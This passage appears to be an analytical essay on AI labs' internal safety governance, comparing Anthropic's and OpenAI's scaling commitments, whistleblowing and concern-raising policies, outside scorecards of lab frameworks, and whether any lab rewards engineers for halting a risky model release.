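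Each promise requires Anthropic to be confident about all its competitors at once. Suppose it has four, and is 90% sure of each that it won't soon build a highly capable model. If their chances are independent, the probability that none of them will is

0.9^4 ≈ 66%

That is hardly clear evidence. To be 95% sure about all four, Anthropic would have to be almost 99% sure about each. Labs keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely be that sure.

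These conditions are no longer hypothetical. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The first promise probably still doesn't apply, because by Amodei's account the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

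Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models anyway (Eadicicco, 2026). It clarified in an April revision of its policy that it could still pause in circumstances the policy didn't cover. In his November essay, Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry had to slow down. He called Anthropic's recent measures first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current, so for now the executives who began the pause can end it whenever they choose.

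### What Anthropic's staff can report

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate policy on reporting breaches of its scaling policy. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, though that person could also be an executive.

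Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document what it finds and protect the person who made them from retaliation. It also updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. This is one of the better provisions in any of these documents, because directors may notice a pattern across several unproven reports about the same testing team that they couldn't see from any one of them.

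The main weakness is that these reports must concern a breach of the policy, so a tester who finds a serious danger in a model has no breach to report if Anthropic has followed every step. The February rewrite probably made this more common, because it moved many of Anthropic's plans into a "roadmap" of public goals that are not hard commitments. Anthropic reports when it misses one of these goals, but it has not broken a promise. Under the original policy, a tester who saw training continue without the required safeguards could have reported a breach, whereas now the tester might only have a disagreement with management.

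AIWI, the nonprofit that supports AI company staff, called the policy partial because Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under rules it hasn't published. But AIWI credited Anthropic as the first leading lab to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system. AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the rate of retaliation, and to publish the results. In December 2025 no AI company was doing so.

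In February, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations, and it published the changes in March (Anthropic, 2026). A tester with a vague doubt may find it much easier to ask a question than to accuse a colleague of breaking the rules. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

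### OpenAI's safety group and its leaders

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main danger levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having such a group, the highest score of the 12 companies. They gave it only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. An engineer's best chance of stopping a release is therefore to persuade the group, which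 then has to persuade the leaders.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the change as an admission that the old rules were out of date. But OpenAI still used the existing framework when it rated Astra "Critical" in September.

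OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, suggests where the rewrite may lead. OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, and it was still working on a framework to make this a rule. If it adopts one, somebody will have to approve the documents, and that person could stop a dangerous model long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers controls on models from research through internal deployment to public release.

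In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain to regulators how its practices fit California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

It is less clear who now does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even a reorganisation that kept the team could make it harder to credit people for stopping releases, since new managers may not know what their staff prevented last year.

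### Reviewed but not investigated

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) lets employees and contractors raise any good-faith concern that a model might harm customers or society, not just breaches of a safety framework. OpenAI's examples include gaps in the launch process and weak protection against misuse. The policy also encourages people to speak up about something that "feels off". The testers who thought GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off would have had good reason to use it.

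If somebody reports misconduct, such as a breach of the law or company policy, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved to find out whether it happened. If somebody escalates a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team instead consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

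There is a good argument for treating technical disagreements differently from misconduct, because an investigator looks for someone who broke a rule, while a tester and a product manager may only disagree about the evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels also review technical disagreements without accusing anyone, but they reach their own view on the technical question, and employees can appeal. OpenAI's compliance team can close a concern once it is satisfied that the right people have the facts, even if those people then make a bad decision. OpenAI's policy does not provide for holding a release during the review.

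OpenAI's policy also sets no deadline for a safety review. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30, but it lists those times only under the misconduct procedure. Even 30 days would be too long for a tester concerned about a launch the following week.

Misconduct and safety concerns can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. A tester who discovers that a colleague skipped a required test may not know whether the colleague did so deliberately, and the answer could determine whether anyone investigates.

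OpenAI bans retaliation, which it defines to include isolating people or reducing their responsibilities, but not "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who lowers a tester's rating after a delayed launch could claim that this exclusion applies. A hold-harmless rule would remove much of this ambiguity by forbidding managers to lower a rating because of the delay.

The policy protects staff who report to outside authorities, such as a regulator or Congress, even if they don't tell OpenAI first. Outside evaluators such as METR don't count as authorities, so a researcher who gave METR more than OpenAI had approved might have no protection under this part of the policy. This limit is important given the disputed dismissals in October. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) also reminded staff that they may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

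### How outsiders score the labs

AIWI assessed OpenAI's earlier three-page whistleblowing policy against the EU's whistleblower directive and principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Lawyers and researchers who specialise in whistleblowing contributed to the assessment. AIWI then checked the new 13-page policy and found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

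Some of the eight out of 13 were only partly met, so the true mark would be below 62%. AIWI counts the new deadlines as one of the three main improvements, although OpenAI lists them only for misconduct. AIWI found remaining gaps, including no way to appeal and no published monitoring of how well the system works. It called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, but at the time only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one. It also acknowledged that OpenAI might do more in practice than the document describes.

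Stelling and colleagues used a broader method, scoring each of the 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk culture (how far awareness of risk is part of everyday work), eight of the 12 scored 10% or less. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for practices such as safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI got 50% for stating that it might survey its employees. None of these practices involves pay or promotion.

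Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so they gave no credit for promises in other documents. They gave OpenAI 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, reasoning that it did not commit to non-retaliation, but its separate whistleblowing policy had banned retaliation since 2024. They gave xAI 75% for a promise in its framework, although AIWI lists xAI among the companies that have not published a whistleblowing policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that published commitments may not match what companies do.

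Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 50% tied for the highest mark for promising to halt work when safeguards fall short, but it was for the commitment Anthropic dropped in February. All 12 companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic now promises not to restrict what its external reviewers publish, except to protect confidential information.

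The most encouraging result is in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would score 75%. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, already has a dedicated risk committee, while most of the others have none. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap between 20% and 75% may exist because labs haven't adopted methods that banks and airlines have long used.

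The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, assesses more than labs' written frameworks. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave labs letter grades based on evidence for 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The overall grade covers everything from current harms to whistleblowing, so it can't show how a lab would treat an engineer who stopped a release.

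### Whether any lab publishes a reward

Neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy contains a hold-harmless rule or a reward for stopping a release, and the other five companies aren't known to have published either. A few existing schemes come close.

Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways round a model's safeguards. It also aims for its own testers to become better at this than all the bounty participants combined. Outsiders who find a serious fault have a published route to payment, while employees who find the same fault get only their salary and whatever their manager decides to add. The lab could extend the bounty to staff whose normal job isn't testing, and pay for the finding whether or not it led the lab to stop or withhold a release.

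In October 2024 Anthropic also described non-binding plans for a security programme to "incentivize risk reporting". The plans concerned threats from insiders, such as an employee who might steal a model. Anthropic didn't explain what the incentive would be. Microsoft decided to base part of its executives' pay on security, which is a more definite example, but this rewards progress on security plans rather than decisions to hold back a model.

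The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official standard on staff incentives. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. This could include giving staff who assess and reduce the most serious risks enough independence and appropriate incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking. It could also include an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

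These are examples, so a company can follow the code without changing anybody's bonus. The code also doesn't specify which incentives are appropriate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the full code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a lab could have described its incentives to regulators without making them public.

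A lab could also have a reward that it has described to nobody outside, since companies rarely publish the guides their managers use to rate engineers. How much the public silence reveals depends on how likely a lab with such a reward would be to publicise it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a particular lab has one, and that a lab with one would publish it 30% of the time. If the lab has published nothing, the chance that it has a reward falls only slightly:

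(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 15%

If a lab with a reward would publish it 90% of the time, the chance that a silent lab has one falls to about 2%. Anthropic would probably publish a reward more readily than most labs, because Amodei describes publicising responsible practices as part of its strategy for getting rivals to copy them. Its silence is therefore somewhat better evidence that it has no formal reward. Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published their full whistleblowing policies when AIWI last checked, so the lack of a published reward at those labs is very weak evidence that none exists.

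Stock market rules will reveal only a little about how labs reward engineers. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, has to disclose how it pays its top executives but not how it rates its engineers. An outside auditor could ask to see the rating guides and the promotion records of people who objected to a launch. A job candidate can ask whether a product team still gets its bonus when somebody stops the release, and whether that policy is in writing.
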